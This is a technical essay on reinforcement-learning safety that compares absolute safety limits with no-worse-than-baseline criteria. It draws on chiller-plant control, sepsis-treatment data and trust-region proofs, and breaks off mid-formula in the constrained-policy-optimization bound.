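# Absolute safety or no loss of safety: must a learned policy be safe outright, or only no less safe than its baseline?

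## The two standards and the argument for the weaker one

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a computer program learns, through trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Before putting a learned policy in charge of a machine, a vehicle or a building, people have to decide what counts as safe enough, and they use two different standards. Absolute safety requires that the policy itself never break certain limits, or break them with at most a stated probability. The no-degradation criterion requires only that the policy be no less safe than a baseline, usually whatever already does the job. The argument for this second standard is that it is sufficient if people have already accepted the baseline as safe.

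### A chiller plant with two controllers

Large air-conditioning systems are a useful example because they already have a working controller. A chiller plant cools the water that carries heat out of a building. In most plants, hand-written rules called the Sequence of Operations determine which chillers and pumps run and their target temperatures and flow rates. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane alternated between these rules and a learned controller at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller recommended target values for the existing control system to track. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it returned control to the hand-written rules whenever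 it had no safe action left.

The engineers set 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on later sensor readings. They could guarantee the action limits because the program discarded any forbidden action before choosing. Luo and colleagues found the sensor limits impossible to guarantee, because keeping to them requires correctly predicting what the plant will do next. Averaged over one of the trials, the learned controller kept to the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules, which also broke them at times. Energy use fell by about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other.

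If the facility manager requires that no sensor reading ever cross its limit, the learned controller fails, and so does the rule-based controller it replaced. If the manager requires only that the learned controller cross the limits no more often than the old one, it seems to pass, though "comparable" is a looser term than "no worse".

### States, actions, return and cost

In the chiller plant a step lasts five minutes. At each step the plant is in some state, which for the controller is a list of 50 sensor measurements. The controller chooses an action, here a set of 12 settings, and receives a reward, here the energy that the plant used in those five minutes with a minus sign in front. The policy, written π, maps states to actions. Its expected return is the average total reward that it collects:

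J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. Expected cost has the same form, with a harm score c in place of the reward. Oddly, this means that with five-minute steps and the same γ, an accident a little over eight hours away counts for about a third as much as an accident now. Luo and colleagues used a fixed look-ahead window instead of discounting, partly because facility managers find it easier to understand.

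Some researchers measure harm separately from the reward, and others include it in the reward. This choice affects what it means to say that a policy has got "no worse". In the chiller plant, the reward depends only on energy use, so a rising return doesn't show whether the policy stays within the sensor limits.

A safety standard must also specify when the policy has to be safe. If engineers train it in a simulator, only the final policy runs on the real system. The chiller team had no good simulator. It retrained its model every day on the latest data and used the result to run the plant, so over a three-month trial the buildings depended on dozens of slightly different policies. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, point out that a good final policy is not enough in this situation, because most learning algorithms oscillate before they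 reach it and some intermediate policy may be dangerous. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) observes that chemical plants typically need their limits to hold at every time step, both during and after training, whereas standard methods mostly deliver limits that hold on average for the finished policy.

A common remedy is to start from a policy that already works. In a field test of home heating, described in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), the learning program began by imitating the house's historical controller, a "safe but suboptimal" start, and improved from there. A designer can also use both standards on one system. In this test, the engineers added an absolute requirement that no policy, whatever it had learned, could set the thermostat below 17°C.

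### Absolute safety, including the kind that permits failures

The strict form of absolute safety is zero violations. In the notation of Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the cost at every step must stay under its threshold with probability 1. The looser form caps the probability of failure over a whole run:

P[ the system enters an unsafe state at any step ] ≤ δ

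In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues extend a training method to limits of this kind, such as a cap on the chance that a robot hits an obstacle during an episode. They try the method on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

Much of the field instead limits expected cost, which is easy to mistake for a limit on probability. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows the difference with a toy example. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every run does exactly 5 units of damage. If damage may not exceed 5 on average, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn. Average damage is then also 5, but a sixth of the runs do no damage,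 about a third do more than 5, and some do far more.

An expected-cost limit can enforce a probability limit if the cost is the number of unsafe steps. The chance of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping the expected number at δ also caps the chance at δ. But this cap can reject policies that meet the probability limit. Suppose a policy gets stuck in an unsafe state for 50 steps in one run out of a hundred and has no unsafe steps in the other runs. Its chance of failure is 1 percent, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, so for any δ between 0.01 and 0.5 it meets the probability limit but fails the expected-cost limit.

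A 5 percent cap on the probability of failure is an absolute standard, even though it allows occasional failures, because it doesn't depend on how well the baseline performs. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses such a cap to decide whether a trained controller may take over an industrial process from a conventional one. The operator specifies the conditions the controller will face and the highest acceptable failure probability, 5 percent by default. A program then stress-tests the controller in simulation, estimates its failure probability, adds a safety margin calibrated on 500 other policies, and approves the controller only if the total is within that limit. If there isn't enough evidence to decide, the conventional controller keeps running the process. In simulations of a paper mill and a standard chemical-plant benchmark, the procedure wrongly approved controllers 4.4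 percent of the time, against 8.6 percent for the best rival method.

That rule does not depend on the conventional controller's failure rate. A learned controller that fails 6 percent of the time could not replace a conventional one that fails 10 percent of the time, but a learned controller that fails 4 percent of the time could replace a conventional one that fails 1 percent of the time.

Jang and colleagues compute an empirical safety bound, which is an upper limit on a failure rate, inferred from test or deployment data at a stated confidence. In the simplest case, a controller completes 300 independent runs without a failure. A controller with a true failure rate of 1 percent would do that only about 5 percent of the time, so one can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. An engineer can use such a bound as evidence under either standard, by comparing it with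 a fixed limit or with the old controller's record.

### The no-degradation criterion and the short argument

Write R(π) for the risk of a policy, however one measures it. Absolute safety with a fixed limit requires R(π) ≤ δ. The no-degradation criterion requires

R(new policy) ≤ R(baseline) + τ

where τ is the tolerance, the amount by which the new policy may be worse and still pass. In the strict version τ is zero.

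Researchers have used "safe" in this comparative sense for years. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) contrasts it with the sense used in a lot of earlier work, where safety meant avoiding unsafe states and actions, and defines a safe policy as one that performs at least as well as a baseline policy. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues have industrial equipment such as gas turbines in mind. They aim to learn from recorded data a policy that is "with high probability, at least approximately as good" as the existing controller.

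The probability in that phrase is a property of the learning algorithm, as *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) makes explicit. It is the chance that the algorithm returns a policy that meets the required level of performance, not the chance that the policy avoids an accident once it is running.

No single text founded the argument that no degradation is enough, and versions of it turn up in several fields. The plainest is in the introduction to *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*. Papini and colleagues require that each new policy perform no worse than the one before, a condition known as monotonic improvement, and draw the consequence in one line: "if the initial policy is safe, so will be all the subsequent ones." They go on to build a training algorithm around that condition. Spelled out for risk, with policies numbered from 0, the argument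 is an induction:

R(π_k) ≤ R(π_{k−1}) ≤ … ≤ R(π₀) ≤ δ

Each inequality except the last means that one update did no harm, and the last means that the starting policy was acceptable. Without the last, we know only that the system is no worse than it was at the start, which could be very bad. Papini and colleagues also assume that the reward captures every danger, so that lower performance and greater danger are the same thing. What else the argument needs is a separate subject.

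If the chain holds, every later policy meets the absolute limit δ, so meeting the weaker standard at each update is enough to meet the stronger one. The weaker standard also requires less proof at each update, because it is enough to show that the new policy is no more dangerous than the last, without establishing how dangerous it is. The chain cannot guarantee zero violations if the starting policy sometimes fails. The chiller plant's old rules broke the sensor limits, and a successor that is only as safe as those rules will also break the limits.

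The no-degradation standard is stricter than a fixed limit when the starting policy is already safer than the limit requires. Suppose the limit is 5 percent and the starting policy fails 1 percent of the time. An update that raises the rate to 4 percent satisfies the fixed limit but violates the no-degradation standard. The guarantee that Mestres and colleagues prove for their method allows this kind of decline. If training starts from a safe policy, then with high probability every later policy meets the limit to within a small margin. But the bound depends less on how safe the first policy was as updates accumulate, so a policy that began far inside the limit may end up close to it.

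### Why people want the comparison

Zero risk is rarely achievable, and safety standards do not require it. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, gives drafters of international standards guidance on how to write about safety. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context. The guide's first edition had a similar definition, "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Guide 51 is still the reference point, and IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements it for settings where people and machines work together. According to Guide 51, every product carries some risk, so the public is mistaken when it takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards,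 as it often does.

This rules out zero violations as a general demand, but it gives only limited support to the no-degradation criterion. Tolerable risk is a level, so the definition is closer to a fixed limit than to a comparison. Guide 51 does let drafters evaluate a risk by comparison with similar products, and a long-accepted controller is decent evidence of what people will tolerate. But the guide also calls for a review of the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes a safer product affordable, so a baseline that society accepted ten years ago can become unacceptable even if its risk has not increased.

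A second attraction of the weaker standard is that a baseline reflects requirements that nobody has managed to write down. The chiller team spent a lot of time on its list of limits. Facility managers could look at a situation and tell whether something was wrong, but they could not list in advance everything that might go wrong, and some of the limits they did write down contradicted each other. Several times, the engineers discovered that a limit was too tight only when they noticed that the old controller had done something the learned controller was forbidden to do.

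A difference from the baseline can also be easier to measure than absolute performance. Weather and occupancy change a chiller plant's energy use whichever controller is running it, so a figure for one controller alone is hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers day by day, discarded the two hours after each handover, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and load. Much of what they could not control then affected both controllers alike and cancelled out of the difference. Errors in a model can cancel in the same way. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016) found that the standard way of guarding against model error can be overly conservative. They instead optimised the difference between the new policy and the baseline, returning to the baseline where the model was unreliable. They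 also proved that solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

Measuring a difference is easier only when the outcome occurs often enough to measure. The plant recorded its energy use every five minutes. If the concern had been an equipment failure that happens once in ten years under the old rules, a three-month trial would most likely have seen none from either controller, and the comparison would have been almost uninformative, even with matched weather. When failures are rare and independent, estimating the gap between two failure rates takes more data than estimating one of them to the same precision. Even for ordinary performance, Scholl and colleagues found that some methods that provably do no worse than the baseline needed huge amounts of data before they gave both a good policy and a bound tight enough to be useful.

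## What a no-degradation criterion must specify

The short argument is valid as a string of inequalities, but the symbol R, for risk, stands in for a lot of decisions. Applied to a real system, the argument needs five premises:

1. The initial policy is acceptably safe.
2. The measure of risk captures the harm that matters.
3. Each update preserves the measured level of safety.
4. The conditions of use stay comparable.
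5. The errors permitted at each update do not add up.

### What goes wrong without each premise

If the baseline policy is unsafe, a learned policy can meet the no-degradation criterion and still be just as unsafe. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) criticise safe policy improvement on these grounds in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Its methods assume that the baseline is safe and don't guarantee a minimum level of safety for the result. For example, the well-known algorithm SPIBB keeps the baseline's behaviour, including any dangerous behaviour, wherever there is little recorded data.

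The baselines in Galesloot and colleagues' experiments were poor. In a task where a boat has to stay near the edge of a waterfall without going over, the baseline chose its actions at random 95 percent of the time. They therefore added an absolute requirement, which they call a shield. Someone has to list the unsafe states in advance. A program then uses the data to estimate the worst plausible chance that an action leads to one of those states, and removes the action if that chance is too high. The shield applies to both the baseline and the new policy. In the largest task, a Pac-Man maze, the worst 1 percent of training runs with the shield produced better policies than the average run without it.

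If the safety measure leaves out some kind of harm, that harm can grow while the score stays the same. A warehouse robot judged only on collisions may learn to brake so hard that it drops its load.

If each update is compared only with the one before, the criterion does not correct for an update that makes the policy worse, because the next comparison uses the worse policy as its baseline.

If conditions change, the old and new policies can both become more dangerous. Suppose a company moves its delivery robots from a quiet campus to a city centre. The new policy may still be no less safe than the old one, but nobody accepted the old one for city streets.

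Small permitted errors can also accumulate. A tolerance of 0.1 percentage points per update permits a loss of 5 points over 50 updates.

Engineers can design a training algorithm to preserve a measured level and limit how much errors build up. The other premises are claims about the world and about what people will accept, which no algorithm can establish.

### Reward, cost and the trouble with mixing them

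Papini and colleagues assume that the reward captures danger. The usual way to make it do so is to subtract a penalty for harm from a score for performance. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per parcel and loses 50 points per collision. The old policy averages 100 parcels and 0.2 collisions a day, for a score of 90. A faster policy averages 130 parcels and 0.6 collisions, so the score rises to 100 even though collisions have tripled.

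With λ as the penalty per unit of harm, the arithmetic is

change in score = change in performance − λ × change in harm

so a big enough gain in performance hides any loss of safety. A larger λ moves the problem without removing it. A penalty above 75 points per collision would reject this policy, but an even faster one could pass again. Designers mix the two signals because it is convenient. As Wachi and colleagues note, if reward and cost use the same discount factor, the expected total of the mixture is simply the mixture of the two expected totals, so standard algorithms can work with it. All seven of the common safety constraints in their survey nevertheless keep harm separate from the reward, either as a cost or as a set of unsafe states.

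A no-degradation criterion can apply to each objective separately. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) requires that, with high probability, the new policy do at least as well as the baseline on every objective, up to a small tolerance. The user can still weight the objectives to choose what to improve, but the weights no longer determine what counts as safe. The user also doesn't have to choose a limit for each type of harm, because the baseline's performance sets it.

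They tried this on hospital records of 20,954 intensive-care patients, to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis. One signal gave +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. A separate signal gave a 10-point penalty for any treatment that clinicians had given fewer than ten times in the same kind of case. Nobody can estimate the effects of such rare treatments well from the records, though rarity doesn't in itself make a treatment harmful.

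| Policy | Estimated survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment charge (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Learned, survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Learned, survival only, but no worse than clinicians on either signal | 66.1 | 13.4 |

The separate requirements gave up nearly all of the estimated improvement in survival. These estimates come from old records and are least reliable for treatments that the records rarely contain. Clinicians usually gave no vasopressors in 722 of the 750 patient states, and the survival-only policy recommended them in 562 of those, so it is hard to know how much of the 97.7 is real. Satija and colleagues warn against treating any of these policies as ready for hospital use.

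A mixed score can work. When the two signals had equal weight, a policy trained on the mixture alone beat the clinicians on both, with 87.2 for survival and 2.4 for rare treatments. Satija and colleagues call that weighting a rare case. In their simulated tests, the mixed score often produced policies worse than the baseline on one objective, regardless of the amount of data.

### Averages and rare situations

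Even a separate and accurate measure of harm has to be combined across situations, and an average can hide a serious loss. Suppose that common situations make up 99 percent of use and rare ones 1 percent, and that the old policy fails 1 percent of the time in both. A new policy halves the failure rate in common situations but fails in a fifth of the rare ones. Per million uses:

| Situation | Old failure rate | New failure rate | Old failures | New failures |
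|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (99%) | 1% | 0.5% | 9,900 | 4,950 |
| Rare (1%) | 1% | 20% | 100 | 2,000 |
| All | 1% | 0.695% | 10,000 | 6,950 |

The average failure rate has fallen by almost a third, but failures in rare situations have risen twentyfold. The new policy therefore meets a no-degradation criterion applied to the average, but not one applied to each situation.

Whether to reject the new policy depends on how much harm each failure does. If all failures are equally harmful, rejecting it means accepting 3,050 more failures per million uses. If a failure in a rare situation does more than about 2.6 times the harm of one in a common situation, the new policy increases total harm. This is quite likely when the rare situations are emergencies. Who bears the harm may also matter if the rare situations mostly affect one group of people.

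Random testing can easily miss the problem. A test of 300 randomly chosen uses would contain about three rare situations, and the new policy would handle all three without failing about half the time. Testers have to seek out the rare situations and count them separately. The same applies to unusual prompts to a language model.

When a policy makes a sequence of decisions, a situation-by-situation comparison can miss a loss of overall safety, because the policy also affects which situations arise. For example, a driving policy that crashes once per million kilometres on motorways and ten times per million on mountain roads, and spends 10 percent of its distance on mountain roads, has an overall rate of 1.9 crashes per million kilometres. A new policy that crashes 10 percent less often on both kinds of road, but spends half its distance on mountain roads, has an overall rate of almost 5.

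The remedy is to count later harm as part of each decision. Satija and colleagues require that in every state the new policy's choice of action be no worse than the baseline's, counting everything that would follow if the baseline took over after that action. Turning onto the mountain road more often then counts against the new policy at the junction. They prove that a policy meeting this condition in every state of the estimated model is no worse overall in that model, whichever states it visits.

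A criterion can also consider the tail of the distribution. A common measure is conditional value at risk, the average outcome in, for example, the worst 1 percent of cases. The criterion must then specify what counts as a case. Galesloot and colleagues collected data and trained a policy 1,000 times, then averaged the ten worst results. Their average measures how bad a policy an unlucky training run might produce, which is different from the average over the worst 1 percent of a single policy's days in service.

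### Which baseline, and whether it moves

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* gives the policy currently in use as its example of a baseline, and most work in reinforcement learning does something similar. In other fields, the baseline could be a human doing the same job, a competitor's product, or no system at all. The same policy can pass against one baseline and fail against another. For example, a driving system that crashes twice per million kilometres is safer than a driver who crashes three times, but less safe than a driver who crashes once, or than not travelling.

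The short argument works for only some of these baselines, because it requires one that somebody has accepted as safe. That acceptance usually depends on the setting. If an operator watched the old controller and the new one will run alone, the fair comparison is between the old controller with its operator and the new controller without one.

A baseline can supply the data, serve as the fallback when the new policy is in doubt, and set the level of safety to match, but it need not do all three. The method in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) takes a safe starting policy and a target risk level as separate inputs, and it records rewards and losses separately. The starting policy provides the data, and the user chooses how much risk is acceptable.

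A fixed baseline compares every update with the original policy, while a moving baseline compares each update with the one before, as Papini and colleagues do. Suppose the failure rate falls from 4 percent to 1 percent and then rises to 3 percent. The last policy passes against the fixed baseline but fails against the moving one. A moving baseline preserves each gain, but it makes the standard harder to meet over time, even if the original level was good enough.

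Fixed baselines become outdated in a different way. If engineers retired the original policy three years ago, its failure rate reflects the conditions at that time, so comparing it with the current policy's rate mixes changes in the policy with changes in the world. The cleanest solution is to keep running the original on a share of today's cases, much as the chiller team alternated its two controllers. That isn't always possible, and it may be hard to justify if the original is clearly worse.

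### Tolerance and confidence

Because nobody knows the true risk of either policy, a usable criterion has to include a margin and a level of confidence:

P[ R(new policy) ≤ R(baseline) + τ ] ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the chance of wrongly approving a policy that is worse than the baseline by more than the tolerance τ. Galesloot and colleagues point out that most safe policy improvement allows such a tolerance, so a policy described as an improvement may not improve on the baseline.

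τ can only be judged against the baseline's failure rate. A τ of one percentage point is a modest change if the baseline fails 20 percent of the time, but it allows eleven times as many failures if the baseline fails 0.1 percent of the time.

A proof can also come with a tolerance so wide that it rules nothing out. Satija and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's value in every state falls short of the baseline's by at most

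ε · v_max / (1 − γ)

where ε controls how far the new policy may depart from the baseline and v_max is the largest value a policy can have. In their simulated tests the discount factor γ was 0.99. With ε = 0.1, one of the settings they used, the permitted shortfall is ten times v_max, which is more than any policy could lose. In those tests the policies did worse than the baseline less than 10 percent of the time, which is decent evidence for the method, but it is evidence from the tests and the theorem adds little to it at that setting.

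A no-degradation criterion must specify what the data have to show, and with what confidence, before a policy is approved. If a policy is approved unless the data show that it is worse than the baseline, almost any policy will pass when there is little data. It is safer to approve a policy only if the data show that it is good enough. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) does this with an algorithm that adopts a new policy only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the improvement is favourable, and otherwise keeps the baseline. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the algorithm returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5 percent of the time.

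*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models that generate N answers and return the one with the best score. Its "no-harm" rule moves from one answer to several only if the lower confidence bound on the improvement is above zero. The bounds must hold for all candidate values of N at once, because the highest of many estimates tends to be high partly by chance. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the amount of data grows.

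Both of these rules require more than no degradation, because a policy must show evidence of improvement to pass. At 95 percent confidence and with zero tolerance, a policy exactly as safe as the baseline would pass only about 5 percent of the time. So besides allowing small losses of safety, a tolerance keeps a cautious test from rejecting nearly every policy that is only as safe as the baseline.

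The criterion must also specify how to compare the two policies. The standard test, according to *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, compares a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's performance with an optimistic estimate of the baseline's. If the model of the world is uncertain enough, the baseline fails this test when compared with itself. Directly estimating the difference in performance avoids this problem.

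### Who uses the system, and how much

Total harm depends on the number of uses as well as the failure rate per use. Suppose a system does harm once in 100,000 uses and people use it a million times a year, so it does harm 10 times a year. An update leaves the rate unchanged, but use grows a hundredfold. The system now does harm 1,000 times a year. To keep the total at 10, the rate would have to fall to one in 10 million.

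The risk to an individual user has not changed, so it would be odd to call the system more dangerous to use. Whether society is worse off depends on what people did before. If the extra uses replace something that did harm twice as often, total harm has fallen, but if they are a new activity, it has risen by 990 harms. A criterion based on the rate per use does not distinguish between these cases.

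The number of uses matters most when a single failure would be a catastrophe. If each use carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 1 percent over 10,000 uses and about 63 percent over a million. Every update could satisfy the no-degradation criterion while the total risk rises with use in this way.

Growth usually changes the mix of users as well. The policy that failed in 0.5 percent of common situations and 20 percent of rare ones had a lower average failure rate than the old policy only because rare situations made up just 1 percent of the total. If their share rises to 5 percent, its average failure rate becomes 1.475 percent, while the old policy's stays at 1 percent. Satija and colleagues explicitly leave changing environments out of their analysis, so their guarantee applies only to the hospital, or the simulated grid, that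 produced the data.

### Which versions imply which

Some versions of the criterion are strictly stronger than others, assuming that the true risks are known and the tolerance is zero.

| If the new policy is no worse... | then it is also no worse... | but the reverse fails because... |
|---|---|---|
| in any situation, counting later harm | on average, for any mix of starting situations | common situations can improve while rare ones get worse |
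| on any type of harm | on any weighted total of harms, if no weight is negative | a fall in one type can cover a rise in another |
| than the previous policy, at every update | than the original policy | the policy can improve and then lose part of the gain |
| at any level of harm, in the chance of exceeding it | on average, and in the worst 1 percent of runs | the average can fall while the worst runs get worse |

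Other versions of the criterion do not imply each other. Suppose one policy does 1 unit of harm in every run, and a second does 50 units in one run out of a hundred and none in the rest. Replacing the first with the second lowers average harm but greatly increases harm in the worst 1 percent of runs. Replacing the second with the first does the reverse.

A new policy can have a lower expected number of unsafe steps than the old one and still have a higher probability of any unsafe step. Suppose the old policy gets stuck in an unsafe state for 50 steps in 1 percent of runs, and the new one spends a single step in an unsafe state in 40 percent of runs. The expected number of unsafe steps falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but the probability of an unsafe run rises from 1 percent to 40 percent. A fixed cap on the expected number, by contrast, also caps the probability, though this holds exactly only without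 discounting. Mestres and colleagues show that with a discount factor below 1, the probability can slightly exceed its limit unless the designer tightens the constraint to compensate.

The share of time spent in safe states has the same weakness. A policy with exactly one unsafe step in every 100-step run is safe 99 percent of the time, but none of its runs are safe throughout. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) describes averaged conditions of this kind as necessary but not sufficient for a policy to be safe throughout a run.

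The version chosen must therefore match whatever made the baseline acceptable. If a regulator accepted the first policy because fewer than 1 percent of its runs were unsafe, a series of updates that never raises the expected number of unsafe steps does not guarantee that the share of unsafe runs stays below 1 percent. If the criterion allows a tolerance τ against a fixed baseline, the first policy must be at least τ inside the absolute limit to guarantee that later policies stay within it.

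## Proofs that one training update does not make a policy worse

The short argument for the no-degradation criterion works only if every update preserves the measured level of safety. For several training methods, researchers have proved that a single update does this, or that any loss stays below a stated amount. Most of these proofs concern expected return, so they apply to safety only if the reward accounts for the harm. The same mathematics works for expected cost, with the signs reversed.

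### Comparing two policies step by step

The proofs start from an identity known as the performance-difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford used in 2002. It needs two definitions. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the old policy chooses every action. The advantage A(s, a) is the gain or loss from taking action a once in state s and then going back to the old policy:

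A(s, a) = E[ r + γV(s′) ] − V(s)

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. Taking an action with an advantage of −2 gives an expected return two units lower than letting the old policy choose.

According to the lemma, the new policy's expected return is the old policy's plus all the advantages that the new policy collects along the way, discounted as usual:

J(new) = J(old) + E_new[ A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + … ]

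E_new is an average over runs of the new policy. To prove the lemma, write out each advantage in full:

(r₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)) + γ(r₂ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)) + γ²(r₃ + γV(s₃) − V(s₂)) + …

The γV(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γV(s₁) from the second, and the later V terms cancel in the same way. Only the rewards and −V(s₀) remain. The rewards average to J(new), and V(s₀) averages to J(old) because both policies start from the same mix of states.

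So if the new policy's choices have an average advantage of at least zero in every state, the new policy is no worse overall. The state-by-state condition that Satija and colleagues imposed is therefore enough to protect overall performance. But Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, point out that estimation errors will typically leave some states with a negative advantage. The outcome then depends on how often the new policy visits those states, and the engineers only have data from the old policy's runs. The usual shortcut is to use the average advantage over the states that the old policy visited, here called the estimated gain.

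The shortcut can greatly underestimate how often the new policy crashes. Suppose the old driving policy takes a mountain road on 1 percent of trips and drives it slowly, without ever crashing. The new policy takes the road on every trip and drives it fast, which causes a crash on one trip in 100. In the old policy's data, taking the road adds no risk because the old policy drives it safely, and driving fast matters on only the 1 percent of trips that use the road. The shortcut therefore gives an estimate of one crash in 10,000 trips, when the true rate is one in 100.

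### Mixing in a little of the new policy

The estimate goes wrong because the two changes interact, so the error shrinks quickly if each change is rare. Kakade and Langford's method, conservative policy iteration, keeps changes rare. Training produces a candidate policy with a high estimated gain, and at every step the system follows the candidate with a small probability m and the old policy otherwise. The estimate correctly accounts for the first time the candidate changes an action in a run, so an error needs at least two changes. The chance of two changes shrinks in proportion to m², while the estimated gain shrinks only in proportion to m.

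In a slightly simplified form that Schulman and colleagues give, the guarantee is

J(mixture) ≥ J(old) + mG − [2εγ / (1 − γ)²] m²

where G is the estimated gain from switching to the candidate completely, and ε is the size of the candidate's largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any state. If G is positive, a small enough m guarantees an improvement.

But the m that gives the best guarantee is tiny. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the number in square brackets is 19,800, and G cannot be more than 100. Even with G at 100, the best mixture follows the candidate on only about one step in 400. With G at 10, it follows the candidate on about one step in 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is roughly 0.001. Mixtures are also unwieldy, because after 50 updates the system would have to choose among 51 policies.

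### The trust-region bound

Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee from mixtures to any new policy whose action probabilities are close to the old policy's. If the probabilities are close enough, the two policies can be run with the same random numbers so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − m in every state. The chance that they have disagreed before step t is then at most 1 − (1 − m)ᵗ. Until they disagree, they are in the same state, so the estimate has no error. After a disagreement, the estimate can be wrong by at most 4mε per step, where ε is now the size of the largest advantage of any single action. The discounted sum of these errors is at most 4εγm² / (1 − γ)².

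Researchers usually measure the gap between two policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policies are identical. It is never smaller than the square of the smallest possible m, so it can replace m² in the bound:

J(new) ≥ J(old) + estimated gain − [4εγ / (1 − γ)²] × D

where D is the largest KL divergence in any state. An algorithm that always chooses the policy with the highest right-hand side can never make things worse, assuming it knows the advantages exactly. Keeping the old policy makes both the estimated gain and D zero, so the algorithm can always get at least J(old).

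With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the coefficient is 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001 = 39,600. An update with an estimated gain of 0.01 is guaranteed not to make the policy worse only if D is at most 0.01 / 39,600, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The old and new policies could then differ on at most about one decision in 2,000.

The guarantee gets weaker as γ approaches 1:

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible loss of return, if ε = 1 | Coefficient of D | Largest D allowed for an estimated gain of 0.01 |
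|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 360 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 39,600 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3,996,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

This is awkward for safety, because a designer who cares about delayed accidents needs γ to be close to 1.

### What practical algorithms give up

A method that moves this slowly would be almost useless, and Schulman and colleagues didn't use it. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty on divergence and instead caps the divergence at 0.01, about 40,000 times the 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ in the example.

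At a divergence of 0.01 in every state, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound allows a loss of 396. If no action has an advantage below −1, the performance-difference lemma already limits the total loss to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 100, so the bound adds no information. An earlier line in the same proof, before the final simplification, gives a tighter limit of about 36. But few people would accept an update on the grounds that it could lose no more than about a third of the maximum possible loss.

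TRPO departs from the theorem in two other ways. First, it caps the average divergence over the states visited, because capping it in every state is impractical. A policy could then stay within the cap with a divergence of 1 in one state out of a hundred and none elsewhere, which is again the problem of rare situations. Second, TRPO has to estimate the advantages from samples, whereas the proof treats them as known.

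The case for trusting a TRPO update is mostly empirical. The bound covers the worst case, and most updates are far from it, so a bound that rules nothing out doesn't show that the updates are harmful. In simulated swimming, hopping and walking, TRPO learned all the tasks and found the best solutions of the methods tested, and its performance tended to improve steadily. Balancing a pole on a cart was simple enough that Schulman and colleagues could also cap the largest divergence, which had a similar effect but made learning somewhat slower. They found that TRPO needed a final check, which shrinks each step until the estimated objective improves. Without it, the algorithm occasionally took a large step that ruined the policy.

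Later algorithms make the same compromise. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, a simpler successor to TRPO. It explains that the theory calls for a penalty on divergence, but no single penalty works well across problems, or even throughout one training run. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the trust-region bound for training language models on tasks with checkable answers. Its guarantee depends on the largest divergence over all prompts, but the algorithm limits the average over a batch of prompts because the largest is too hard to compute. The model's answers to a few unusual prompts could therefore change a lot without exceeding the limit.

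### A bound on cost

When harm has its own signal, a proof about return is not enough. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, therefore bound expected cost directly. Their algorithm, CPO, looks for the update with the highest estimated gain in reward, subject to two conditions. The new policy's estimated cost must be within a fixed limit, and its average divergence from the old policy must be at most D. They prove that the new policy's true expected cost is then at most

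limit + √(2D) · γε / (1 − γ)²

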